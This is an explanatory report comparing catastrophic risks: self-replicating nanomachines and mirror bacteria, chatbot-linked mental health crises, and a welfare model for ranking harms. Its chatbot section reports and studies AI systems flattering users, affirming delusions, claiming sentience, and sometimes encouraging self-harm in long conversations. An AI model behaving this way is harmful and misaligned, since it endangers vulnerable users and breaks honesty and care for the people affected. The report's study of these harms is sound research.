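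An 11% success rate is much more useful to a designer who can run tests than to one who cannot. Suppose a molecular machine needs ten new proteins, each as hard to design as these. If the designer makes one version of each and tests nothing, the chance that all ten work is about one in four billion. If the designer tests 40 versions of each, the chance of finding a working version of all ten is about 90%. That takes only 400 tests, and robotic laboratories already run tens of thousands. At 2026 success rates, AI still needs experiments, though it may not need many for this part of the job. Making ten proteins work together as a machine would be much harder than making each one bind to a target.

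Scientists also disagree about how well the models understand proteins. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some suspect the models of partly reproducing their training data. OpenAI replies that its model proposed two sequences for one entirely new shape, and that both showed signs of binding although they differed in 44 places. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of such models, describes some that can predict which mutations a protein will tolerate without being trained on mutation data. It treats as a separate question whether their knowledge extends beyond familiar sequences and species. That question is the important one for nanotechnology, because evolution has left no examples of assemblers to learn from.

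### Placing atoms and folding DNA

IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, but the atoms only rested on a cold metal surface. Mechanosynthesis requires making and breaking strong chemical bonds at chosen places, which a Japanese team did with silicon atoms in 2003.

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since gone further with carbon. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes a method that reverses the usual roles in a microscope. Molecules on a flat silicon surface serve as tools, and the researchers bring the microscope's tip to them. The team used this method to pull single hydrogen atoms off the tip. Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have promoted mechanosynthesis for decades, are among the co-authors.

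In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had also added material, placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon and joining them into chains of four. At four degrees above absolute zero, 184 of 197 attempts (93%) succeeded.

This weakens one of Smalley's objections, because the reaction needed neither water nor an enzyme. But the list of reactions that work is still very short, and a 93% success rate is far below the reliability Drexler described. At that rate, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 50%, and of 100 in a row about 0.1%. Freitas's smallest self-copying machine has 70 million atoms, or 35 million pairs. To have an even chance of placing them all correctly, the arm could average only about one mistake per 50 million steps. A machine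 that could detect and repair its mistakes, or work despite some of them, could tolerate a higher error rate, but nobody has built one of those either.

DNA machines are better at copying but worse at building. Researchers have folded DNA into hinges, motors and arms whose movements they can control. In 2017 a team at New York University made small rafts of DNA that copied themselves in growing numbers. The team had to supply ready-made pieces and drive each round of copying with heat and ultraviolet light, so the rafts could not have spread outside the laboratory.

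### Mirror bacteria

The line between nanotechnology and biology is hardest to draw for mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and it has no natural ancestor, so scientists would have to build the first one from individual molecules, after which it would copy itself without help.

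In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect the reversed versions. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack them. Some of the scientists had themselves hoped to work towards mirror life. The group thought that making it was probably at least a decade away.

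Mirror bacteria might grow poorly, because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, and nobody can test how immune systems would respond without first making the bacteria that scientists want to prevent. But the main objections to assemblers do not apply to them. A mirror bacterium would work in water with enzymes, as Smalley required, and the laws of physics treat mirror-image molecules almost identically. There is therefore much less doubt about whether mirror bacteria are possible than about whether self-copying diamond machines are.

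Counting mirror bacteria as nanotechnology raises the estimated probability of a nanotechnology disaster, because at least one kind of self-copying machine is then very probably possible. Counting them as engineered pathogens moves that risk to the pathogen estimate instead. They fit better with pathogens, since biologists would make them and people would experience them as a disease. However, a team that built one out of curiosity would not have designed it to spread or kill, so it would fall outside a strict definition of an engineered pathogen.

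### What the evidence allows us to say about probability

The evidence about self-copying machines is mostly theory and analogy. Calculations suggest that dry, factory-like assemblers break no physical law. Bacteria show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but only in water and with biological materials. Experiments have tested a few of the simplest operations. None of this evidence shows how often disasters would occur, and the people who answered the 2008 survey had even less evidence.

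Breaking the argument into its premises does not solve the problem. The numbers below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier premises hold.

| Premise, by 2100 | A sceptic | A believer |
|---|---|---|
| The machines are physically possible | 20% | 90% |
| AI can design them with little experiment | 5% | 60% |
| A person or AI system builds them | 20% | 80% |
| They outcompete life or escape defences | 10% | 50% |
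| All four | 0.02% | 22% |

The two totals differ by a factor of about a thousand, and existing evidence can't show that either person is unreasonable. Their average would look precise but mean very little. A society may have to decide how much to spend on prevention without a usable probability.

Estimates for the near future can be firmer. In 2026 the best laboratories can join four carbon atoms in a chain, and AI models need many attempts to design a protein that binds to its target. A catastrophe from self-copying machines before 2030 would require extraordinary progress in both design and construction, so it is much less likely than one from an engineered virus, which needs no new kind of machine. Over several decades, the likelihood depends mainly on whether AI becomes far better than people at chemistry. If error rates in mechanosynthesis fell from one in 15 to one in a million, or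 AI-designed molecular machines began to work at the first attempt, the sceptic in the table would have good reason to raise those estimates.

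## Mental health crises linked to chatbots

More than a billion people already use chatbots, and psychiatrists have treated patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot. Researchers therefore have real cases to study, whereas self-copying machines may never exist. It is much harder to find out how many of these patients would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

### Four kinds of harm

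"AI psychosis" is the popular name for psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse during heavy chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, notes that it is not an established diagnosis. The main symptom is usually a delusion, a false belief held despite contrary evidence. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă* describes how Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, analysed 20 press reports. The delusions were mostly grandiose, romantic or paranoid. He found no evidence linking chatbots to other psychotic symptoms, such as hallucinations, and prefers the term "AI-associated delusions".

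Suicidality covers suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts, and most people who experience it have no delusions. A chatbot could make it worse by encouraging a suicidal person or failing to suggest that they seek help.

People who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot feel distressed without it and keep using it even when they lose sleep or neglect work or other people. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports on a paper that links emotional relationships with chatbots to "addiction-like attachment", but also to short-term relief from loneliness.

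Loneliness that builds up over months could affect far more people than the other three harms. It is not a crisis in itself, but isolation may make delusions and suicidal thoughts more likely.

### How a chatbot could make someone worse

In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest that delusions arise when a vulnerable person encounters two common chatbot faults: sycophancy, which means agreeing with and flattering the user, and hallucination, which here means making up facts. Sycophancy probably comes partly from training. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) note that companies typically train models on which replies people prefer in short exchanges, and people like to hear that they are right. According to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*, a study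 in *Science* found that AI systems endorsed users' behaviour 49% more than other people did.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has made a great discovery in physics. He asks a friend who knows the subject and who would agree 80% of the time if he were right and 20% of the time if he were wrong. If the friend agrees, his odds should rise fourfold, which raises his estimate from 10% to about 31%. If a chatbot would agree 95% of the time whether he was right or wrong, its agreement isn't evidence, and his estimate should stay at 10%. But if he trusts the chatbot as much as the friend and treats each reply as a fresh opinion, four rounds of agreement will raise his estimate to 97%. This can happen to someone who isn't ill but misjudges how readily the chatbot agrees.

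A friend would get tired or change the subject, but a chatbot will answer at four in the morning. Users can stay up talking to it, and lack of sleep can trigger mania. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who develop delusions or enter a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first.

Long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safeguards. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and hundreds of messages about a secret mission can outweigh its training to question false beliefs. Qubit's *Kiderült, hogy a nagy chatbotok közül melyek hajlamosabbak pszichózisba kergetni a felhasználóit* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated user called Lee, who had mild mental health problems and gradually came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. The researchers rated three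 of the five models tested as high-risk. GPT-4o agreed too readily, Grok 4.1 Fast added invented details, and Gemini 3 Pro tried to calm Lee down but often spoke as if the delusion were true. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the delusion more often, and their safeguards grew stronger as the conversation went on. Safeguards therefore don't have to weaken in long conversations, though the experiment didn't test the effect on real users.

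Finally, time spent with a chatbot may replace time spent with people. Someone who sees fewer friends may become lonelier and has fewer chances to be told that a new belief makes no sense.

### From individual cases to a population-wide crisis

For chatbots to cause a mental health crisis at population scale, four things must be true:

- Distressed people use chatbots a lot.
- Some of them get worse while doing so.
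- The chatbot is a cause of this, and doesn't just attract people who were already becoming ill.
- The effect is large enough to show in national figures.

Good evidence shows that distressed people use chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents had used chatbots for mental health. In Kirk and colleagues' sample of 2,028 British adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these users turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have used it for these purposes.

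### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the largest numbers. OpenAI used automated tools to estimate the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who showed signs of each of three problems. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two shares into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The last column of the table shows the numbers for today's 1.2 billion weekly users if the shares have not changed.

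| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, October 2025 | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so 800 million typical people would include more than 2.6 million with the condition. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts* reports that 4.6 million Americans made a suicide plan in 2024, a little under 2% of adults. If ChatGPT's users made plans at the same rate, and each person who made a plan spent about a month on it and mentioned it to ChatGPT every week, about 0.15% of users would mention a plan in any given week. This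 matches OpenAI's figure without assuming that ChatGPT had any effect on anyone.

At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 2,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect on suicide. Some of them would have written to it about their distress, so a record of such a conversation doesn't by itself show that the chatbot contributed to the death.

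OpenAI warns that its tools flag some people wrongly, which matters a great deal when a condition is rare. Suppose 300 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania and the tool detects 270 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every 2,300 of the other users, that adds about 430 people. The tool would then flag about 700 users, or 0.07%, most of whom show no such signs. OpenAI's figures could also be too low, since people often describe suicidal thoughts indirectly.

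OpenAI's estimates are most useful as a measure of how many vulnerable people ChatGPT reaches. If its replies changed the outcome for only one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be 120 people a week. The estimates don't show whether those people would be better or worse off.

### Patient records and chat logs

Health records show more clearly that some people get worse, because a clinician has examined the patient. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness, most often by strengthening delusions. In others, it may have aggravated suicidal thoughts, mania or eating disorders. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, thinks these cases are "the tip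 of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had written down.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of them and to set off symptoms in only three who had previously been healthy.

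That is about 130 cases per million patients, compared with 700 per million in Denmark, where the researchers also counted harms other than psychosis. Bergson and colleagues think their rate of 0.013% fits OpenAI's figures, which include an estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity means little, because their rate is a share of patients and OpenAI's estimate is a share of messages.

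Of the 28 patients, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. People whose thoughts have recently become strange, and who have no diagnosis yet, may also be more likely to take those thoughts to a chatbot. The patients having a first episode had not necessarily been well before, since 25 of the 28 had a history of taking psychiatric medication.

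Individual cases can also involve causes other than the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had triggered the episode. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time her parents took her to hospital, she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, and either could have contributed to her confusion.

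The best evidence of what chatbots write to people in this state comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. In more than a third of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance. In about a fifth, it claimed or implied that it was sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. In response, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or helped with self-harm about 10% of the time.

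Many of the 19 users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary users. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but it is unclear whether such messages kept people talking or whether people who were already absorbed were more likely to exchange them. The logs do, however, show chatbots giving replies that psychiatrists would consider dangerous.

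Moore and colleagues report that two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had caused dependency, delusions and suicide. Families have also sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. In one case against OpenAI, the family alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. These allegations concern only a few people, so even if courts accepted all of them, they would not show how often such harm occurs.

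### What randomised trials can and can't show

Randomised trials are the best way to separate a chatbot's effects from differences between the people who choose to use it, because participants are assigned to chatbots at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, a joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or use one of two voice modes, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

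On average, participants became very slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and some may have talked more because they were becoming lonelier, so this result does not show that heavy use causes loneliness. The researchers did assign the versions of ChatGPT at random, and outcomes differed only slightly between them.

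Kirk and colleagues went further by adjusting a model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder. In their study, 2,028 people talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People with a warmer version felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. Among people who talked about their feelings with a warm version, there was one additional case of this pattern for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one. This is good evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment, though the 23% can't all have been severely dependent in the medical sense.

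The warmer versions had no measurable effect on emotional health. People who talked about their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. They were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. That group was not randomly assigned, but the comparison suggests that the emotional conversations failed to bring a benefit rather than causing direct harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a more useful comparison group, people who played word games instead, and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health after three weeks.

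*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for slower effects by surveying 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveying 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed closely involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. The researchers attribute a tiny effect, about 0.02 standard deviations, to this loss of human contact. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out, and people may have seen less of their friends because they already felt bad. The study is therefore weak evidence that chatbots displace human contact.

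No trial has been large enough to test whether chatbots cause psychosis. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, so only 0.02 cases would be expected in a four-week trial of 981 people. Even if ChatGPT multiplied the risk by ten, there would probably have been no cases in the trial. Suicide is even rarer, and it would be unethical to give suicidal people a chatbot that might encourage them. Researchers will probably have to rely on health records linked to chat logs to study the worst outcomes.

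### People whom chatbots help

Chatbots also make some people feel better. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session. On four of the seven days they were also significantly less lonely than a comparison group. The relief may not last, since Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions of a chatbot improved people's mood after each conversation, but by less as the weeks went on.

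Chatbots designed for therapy have better results. *The Digital Mirror* describes a trial of a month's treatment with Therabot, involving 210 people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms fell significantly more among people given the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* cites a pooled analysis of 18 trials in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. That reduction in depression would move a person from the 50th percentile of depression to about the 40th, a much larger change than the harm in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

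A chatbot can easily outperform a waiting list in a trial, because people who get any attention tend to report feeling better. Østergaard is unimpressed by the trials so far and sceptical about replacing trained therapists with chatbots. The results are also weak evidence about ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not build as a therapist and which people use without supervision. Still, many people who use a chatbot for support don't have a therapist, so the chatbot isn't replacing one.

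If chatbots help some people and harm others, national suicide figures show only the net effect. Suppose chatbots caused 1,000 suicides a year and prevented 1,500. The total would fall by 500, which would hide the 1,000 deaths. A company could still prevent many of those deaths by fixing the replies that caused them, without losing the benefit to everyone else.

### No clear sign in national figures

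If chatbots were causing many suicides, the effect would probably be noticeable in the United States, where so many people use them. HealthDay's *Age-Adjusted Suicide Rate Increased From 2014 to 2017 and Then Plateaued* (2026) reports a rate of 14.0 per 100,000 in 2017 and 13.7 in 2024, with no significant change in between. According to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), the number of suicides peaked in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, fell until 2024, and then rose by nearly 250 in 2025. Gun suicides reached a record that year, while suicides by other means continued to fall.

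Figures on suicide attempts conflict. HealthDay's *Proportion of ED Visits for Suspected Suicide Down From 2021 to 2025* (2026) reports that suspected attempts fell by 7% as a share of emergency visits. They fell by 21% among 12- to 17-year-olds but rose among adults aged 26 and over. But in surveys, 454,000 more Americans reported an attempt in 2024 than in 2021. That increase could reflect more attempts, a greater willingness to talk about suicide, or both.

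Other changes could be hiding an effect of chatbots. The United States introduced a short national crisis number, 988, in July 2022. TheGrio's *Suicide rates are declining among youth* (2026) reports that suicides among people aged roughly 15 to 34 fell by 11% between 2022 and 2024, amounting to more than 4,000 fewer deaths, and that researchers linked the fall to the new number. The fall might have been larger without chatbots. Other pressures, such as distress among people who lost their jobs, could have raised the number of suicides.

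About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. A 1% rise would be 490 more deaths, which would be easy to miss among ordinary year-to-year changes, while a 10% rise would be 4,900 more and much harder to miss. The data are therefore evidence against a large effect in the United States so far, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. There is even less evidence on psychosis, because few countries publish counts of new cases promptly.

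### How bad it could be

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021. The table shows the effect of a 1% or 10% rise, with each death valued at $10 million for comparison with financial thresholds.

| Rise in suicides worldwide | Extra deaths a year | Time to reach a million deaths | Value of a year's extra deaths | Time to reach $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
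| 1% | 7,270 | 138 years | $73 billion | 17 months |
| 10% | 72,700 | 14 years | $727 billion | 7 weeks |

Neither rise would reach a million deaths within the five years that Saeri and colleagues' survey covers. But deaths are only part of the harm. WHO's *Suicide data* suggests that there may be more than 20 attempts for every adult who dies by suicide, so a 10% rise could mean about 1.5 million more attempts a year.

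It is hard to believe that ChatGPT currently raises the number of suicides worldwide by 10%. Its weekly users are about 15% of the world's population. If their suicide rate started out average, it would have to rise by about two-thirds to raise the world total by 10%. If a third of Americans used ChatGPT weekly, the same effect would have raised US suicides by more than a fifth, which has not happened. A 1% rise in the world total would require a rise of about 7% among users, which the evidence does not rule out. Neither figure is a forecast, and ChatGPT could instead be reducing suicides.

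The mildest harm could do more total damage than the 1% rise in suicides. Suppose 50 million people talked to a chatbot about their feelings every day and each lost a tenth of a point of life satisfaction. Together they would lose 5 million WELLBYs a year, equivalent to about 18,000 early deaths at 280 WELLBYs each. The number of users and the size of the loss are both invented, and Kirk and colleagues' trial is compatible with no loss. But researchers who count only hospital admissions and deaths would miss this kind of harm.

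### What companies and lawmakers have changed

In 2025 OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve ChatGPT's replies. It trained the model to question delusions gently and direct people to professional help, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It estimates that the October update cut replies falling short of its standards by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. In separate tests on difficult conversations, clinicians judged the new model's replies undesirable 39% to 52% less often than GPT-4o's, though they agreed with one another on what counted as undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

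These results measure ChatGPT's replies, not whether fewer users become ill. A 65% cut also leaves about a third of the inadequate replies. The researchers who ran the experiment with Lee rated GPT-5.2 Instant as much safer than GPT-4o, which supports OpenAI's claim of progress. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o, which accounted for 81% of the conversations whose model Moore and colleagues could identify. They also found flattery and delusional content in conversations with GPT-5, though some of these may have taken place before the update.

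Stricter safeguards can do harm too. Talking about suicidal thoughts often helps people, so a chatbot that changed the subject whenever suicide came up might leave some users worse off. Coldness can also hurt users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 16% of people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Companies also have a commercial reason to make chatbots warmer. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones did more to build a relationship with the user. The typical 2025 model was already approaching the level of warmth that caused the most attachment.

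In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI as a therapist. A New York law that took effect that November requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Character.AI also announced in 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended role-play conversations.

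California has had a similar law since January 2026, with extra protections for children. It lets people who have been harmed sue the company. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will give outsiders figures from more than one company, but a rise in referrals could mean either that more users are in danger or that chatbots have become better at detecting danger.

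## A welfare model for choosing among catastrophes

Mass unemployment, pandemic deaths and psychotic episodes all lower people's wellbeing, so one calculation can compare them. The simplest welfare model multiplies four numbers for each harm and ranks the results. We can use it to work out how likely one harm must be to matter as much as another. But when we use it to choose which of several very large harms to prevent, it can lead us to choose the wrong ones, because preventing one changes the value of preventing the others.

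### A simple sum

For each harm, the expected loss per person is

loss = probability × share of people affected × years × points of life satisfaction lost

The model measures each harm in life-satisfaction-years, averaged over everyone in the country. The table sets every probability at 100%, so it shows how bad each harm would be if it happened. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Harm | Share affected | Years | Points lost | Loss per person |
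|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | 5% | 5 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| Pandemic that kills 1% | 1% | 40 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Human extinction | 100% | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Mental health crisis: extra suicides | 0.007% | 40 | 5 | 0.014 |
| Mental health crisis: extra episodes | 0.5% | 1 | 2 | 0.010 |

Ten extra points of unemployment would put about 17 million Americans out of work, or 5% of the population. Someone who dies in the pandemic loses 40 years at 5 points above the neutral point, or 200 life-satisfaction-years. In the mental health crisis, US suicides rise by 10% for five years, causing 24,500 extra deaths. Over the same period there are 340,000 extra episodes of psychosis, mania or severe dependence a year, each lowering a person's life satisfaction by 2 points for a year. The total loss is 0.024 life-satisfaction-years per American, and a crisis a tenth of the size would bring a loss of 0.0024.

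The pandemic is about 11 times as bad as the mass unemployment, so a 9% chance of the pandemic carries the same expected loss as certain mass unemployment. For extinction, the equivalent chance is only 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. The mental health crisis, even if it were certain, would be no worse than a 14% chance of mass unemployment.

These results depend heavily on the size of the pandemic. One that killed 0.09% of people, or about 300,000 Americans, would be as bad as the five years of unemployment, and a smaller one would be less bad.

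Nobody has a usable probability for molecular nanotechnology, but we can work out how high it would have to be. If mass unemployment has probability *q*, and a nanotechnology disaster would cost *L* per person, the two expected losses are equal when the disaster's probability is

*p* = *q* × 0.175 / *L*

| Self-copying machines kill | Chance that matches certain mass unemployment | Chance that matches a 10% risk of mass unemployment |
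|---|---|---|
| 1% of people | 9% | 0.9% |
| 10% of people | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Everyone | 0.09% | 0.009% |

A sceptic who gave such a disaster a 0.02% chance would have to rank it above a 10% risk of mass unemployment if it would kill everyone, but below that risk if it would kill a tenth of humanity. The sceptic would therefore need to estimate how many people the machines would kill, which is as hard as estimating whether anyone could build them.

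### How much the inputs matter

The 0.7 points for unemployment is close to the loss of 0.71 points that Layard and De Neve (2023) report for Britain in *Unemployment*. They also report losses of 0.96 in Germany, 0.45 in the United States and 0.35 in Australia. What Works Wellbeing's *Unemployment, (Re)employment and Wellbeing* puts the gap between unemployed and employed people at about 0.5 points. Multiplying by five years seems reasonable, because Germans who stayed unemployed for four years were still as unhappy as when they first lost their jobs.

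Lost income is a separate harm. Researchers typically find that the other effects of unemployment are twice as large as the effect of losing income. Adding the income loss would therefore raise the figure of 0.7 to about 1.05 and the loss per person from 0.175 to about 0.26.

The calculation also leaves out the effect on people who keep their jobs, who feel less secure when unemployment is high. In the British data, a ten-point rise in a region's unemployment rate is associated with a 0.138-point fall in everyone's life satisfaction. Over five years that adds 0.69 per person, four times the direct loss, for a total of about 0.87. The pandemic would then need a 43% chance of happening, instead of 9%, to match the expected harm of mass unemployment that was certain to happen. The 0.138 estimate has a wide margin of error, and regions with high unemployment often have other problems that make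 people unhappy. It also comes from ordinary differences between regions, which may be a poor guide to the effect of a ten-point rise across a whole country.

The loss from a death is even less certain, because it depends on the neutral point. The 5 points in the table are an average satisfaction of 7 minus a neutral point of 2. The 2 comes from an unpublished survey of 75 people in the UK, which British government guidance cites. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82.

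| Neutral point | Loss from one death | Chance at which the pandemic matches certain mass unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (lowest estimate) | 258 | 7% |
| 2 | 200 | 9% |
| 2.82 (average) | 167 | 10% |
| 6.05 (highest estimate) | 38 | 46% |

Much of this disagreement comes from the wording of the question. People give lower answers when asked at what point life stops being worth living than when asked where satisfaction turns into dissatisfaction. In one British pilot survey, the averages were 1.26 and 5.30. The first question is closer to what the calculation needs, which favours the lower figures. Even after adding the harm to people with jobs, the pandemic would be worse than mass unemployment unless the neutral point were above about 4.8.

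Dupret and Plant's own formula also includes the grief of people who knew the dead, which would make deaths count for more, and a discount for uncertainty about the future, which would make them count for less. A discount of 2% a year would by itself reduce the loss per death from 200 to less than 140.

Adding up points also assumes that a rise from 4 to 5 is as large an improvement as a rise from 8 to 9, as Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* notes. If a point matters more to people who are already miserable, the sum understates the harm of severe mental illness relative to the mild unhappiness of millions.

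### What the available forecasts imply

The pandemic in the table is far larger than the average one in the forecasts for engineered pathogens. Those forecasts imply that AI adds about 30,000 expected deaths a year, which over five years is an expected loss of 0.00375 life-satisfaction-years for each person in the world. Mass unemployment would have the same expected loss if it had only a 2% chance of starting in those five years.

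Very large pandemics could change this. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens that kill more than a tenth of humanity implied at least 80,000 expected deaths a year, and the experts' estimate implied at least 300,000. To match that harm, mass unemployment would need about a 6% chance of happening over five years using the superforecasters' estimate, or 22% using the experts'. The forecasts include pathogens made without AI, so they overstate the risk that AI adds. But they suggest that most of the expected loss may come from disasters much larger than any pandemic in the past century.

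Nobody has a good estimate of the chance of mass unemployment either, so the simple sum cannot show whether mass unemployment or an engineered pathogen has the larger expected loss. The sum does narrow the disagreement to whether the five-year chance of mass unemployment is nearer 2% or 20%, and how likely the worst pandemics are.

### Why large harms cannot be judged one at a time

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, any project is worth doing if its benefit exceeds its cost. This works for a flood barrier, which hardly affects the national economy. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that the test fails for projects large enough to change how rich a society is.

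Their simplest example has two periods, today and later. Two catastrophes will certainly happen later, and each will halve consumption. A society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption in both periods. With risk aversion (η) at 2, the welfare from consuming an amount *C* is −1/*C*, which is always negative and gets closer to zero as consumption rises.

| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
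|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting just one of the two catastrophes is best, though averting both is better than averting neither. Yet each project on its own passes the ordinary test, which is that willingness to pay exceeds the cost. Willingness to pay is the largest share of consumption that a society would give up permanently, starting now, to remove a risk. Here it is 40% for either catastrophe alone, and averting either one costs 35%.

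The 40% is so high because the society still faces the other catastrophe, which is a background risk. If only one catastrophe threatened, people would pay 33% to avert it. When a second one also threatens, they expect to be poorer, and whenever η is above 1, a poorer society suffers more from losing half of what it has.

The amounts the society would pay to avert each catastrophe therefore can't simply be added together. It would pay 40% of its consumption to avert either one alone, but only 60%, not 80%, to avert both. Once it has averted one, it would pay a third of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the 35% cost.

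### Benefits add and costs multiply

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes strike at random and can happen again and again, each time permanently reducing consumption. For each one, *w* is willingness to pay and τ is the share of consumption that averting it would actually cost. The model converts both into changes in welfare:

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − η) − 1

*K* = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

If η is 2 and people would give up half their consumption, *B* is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. If the cost is a third of consumption, *K* is 1/(2/3) − 1 = 0.5. The best policy is to avert the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

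(1 + the sum of the *B*s) / (the product of all the (1 + *K*)s)

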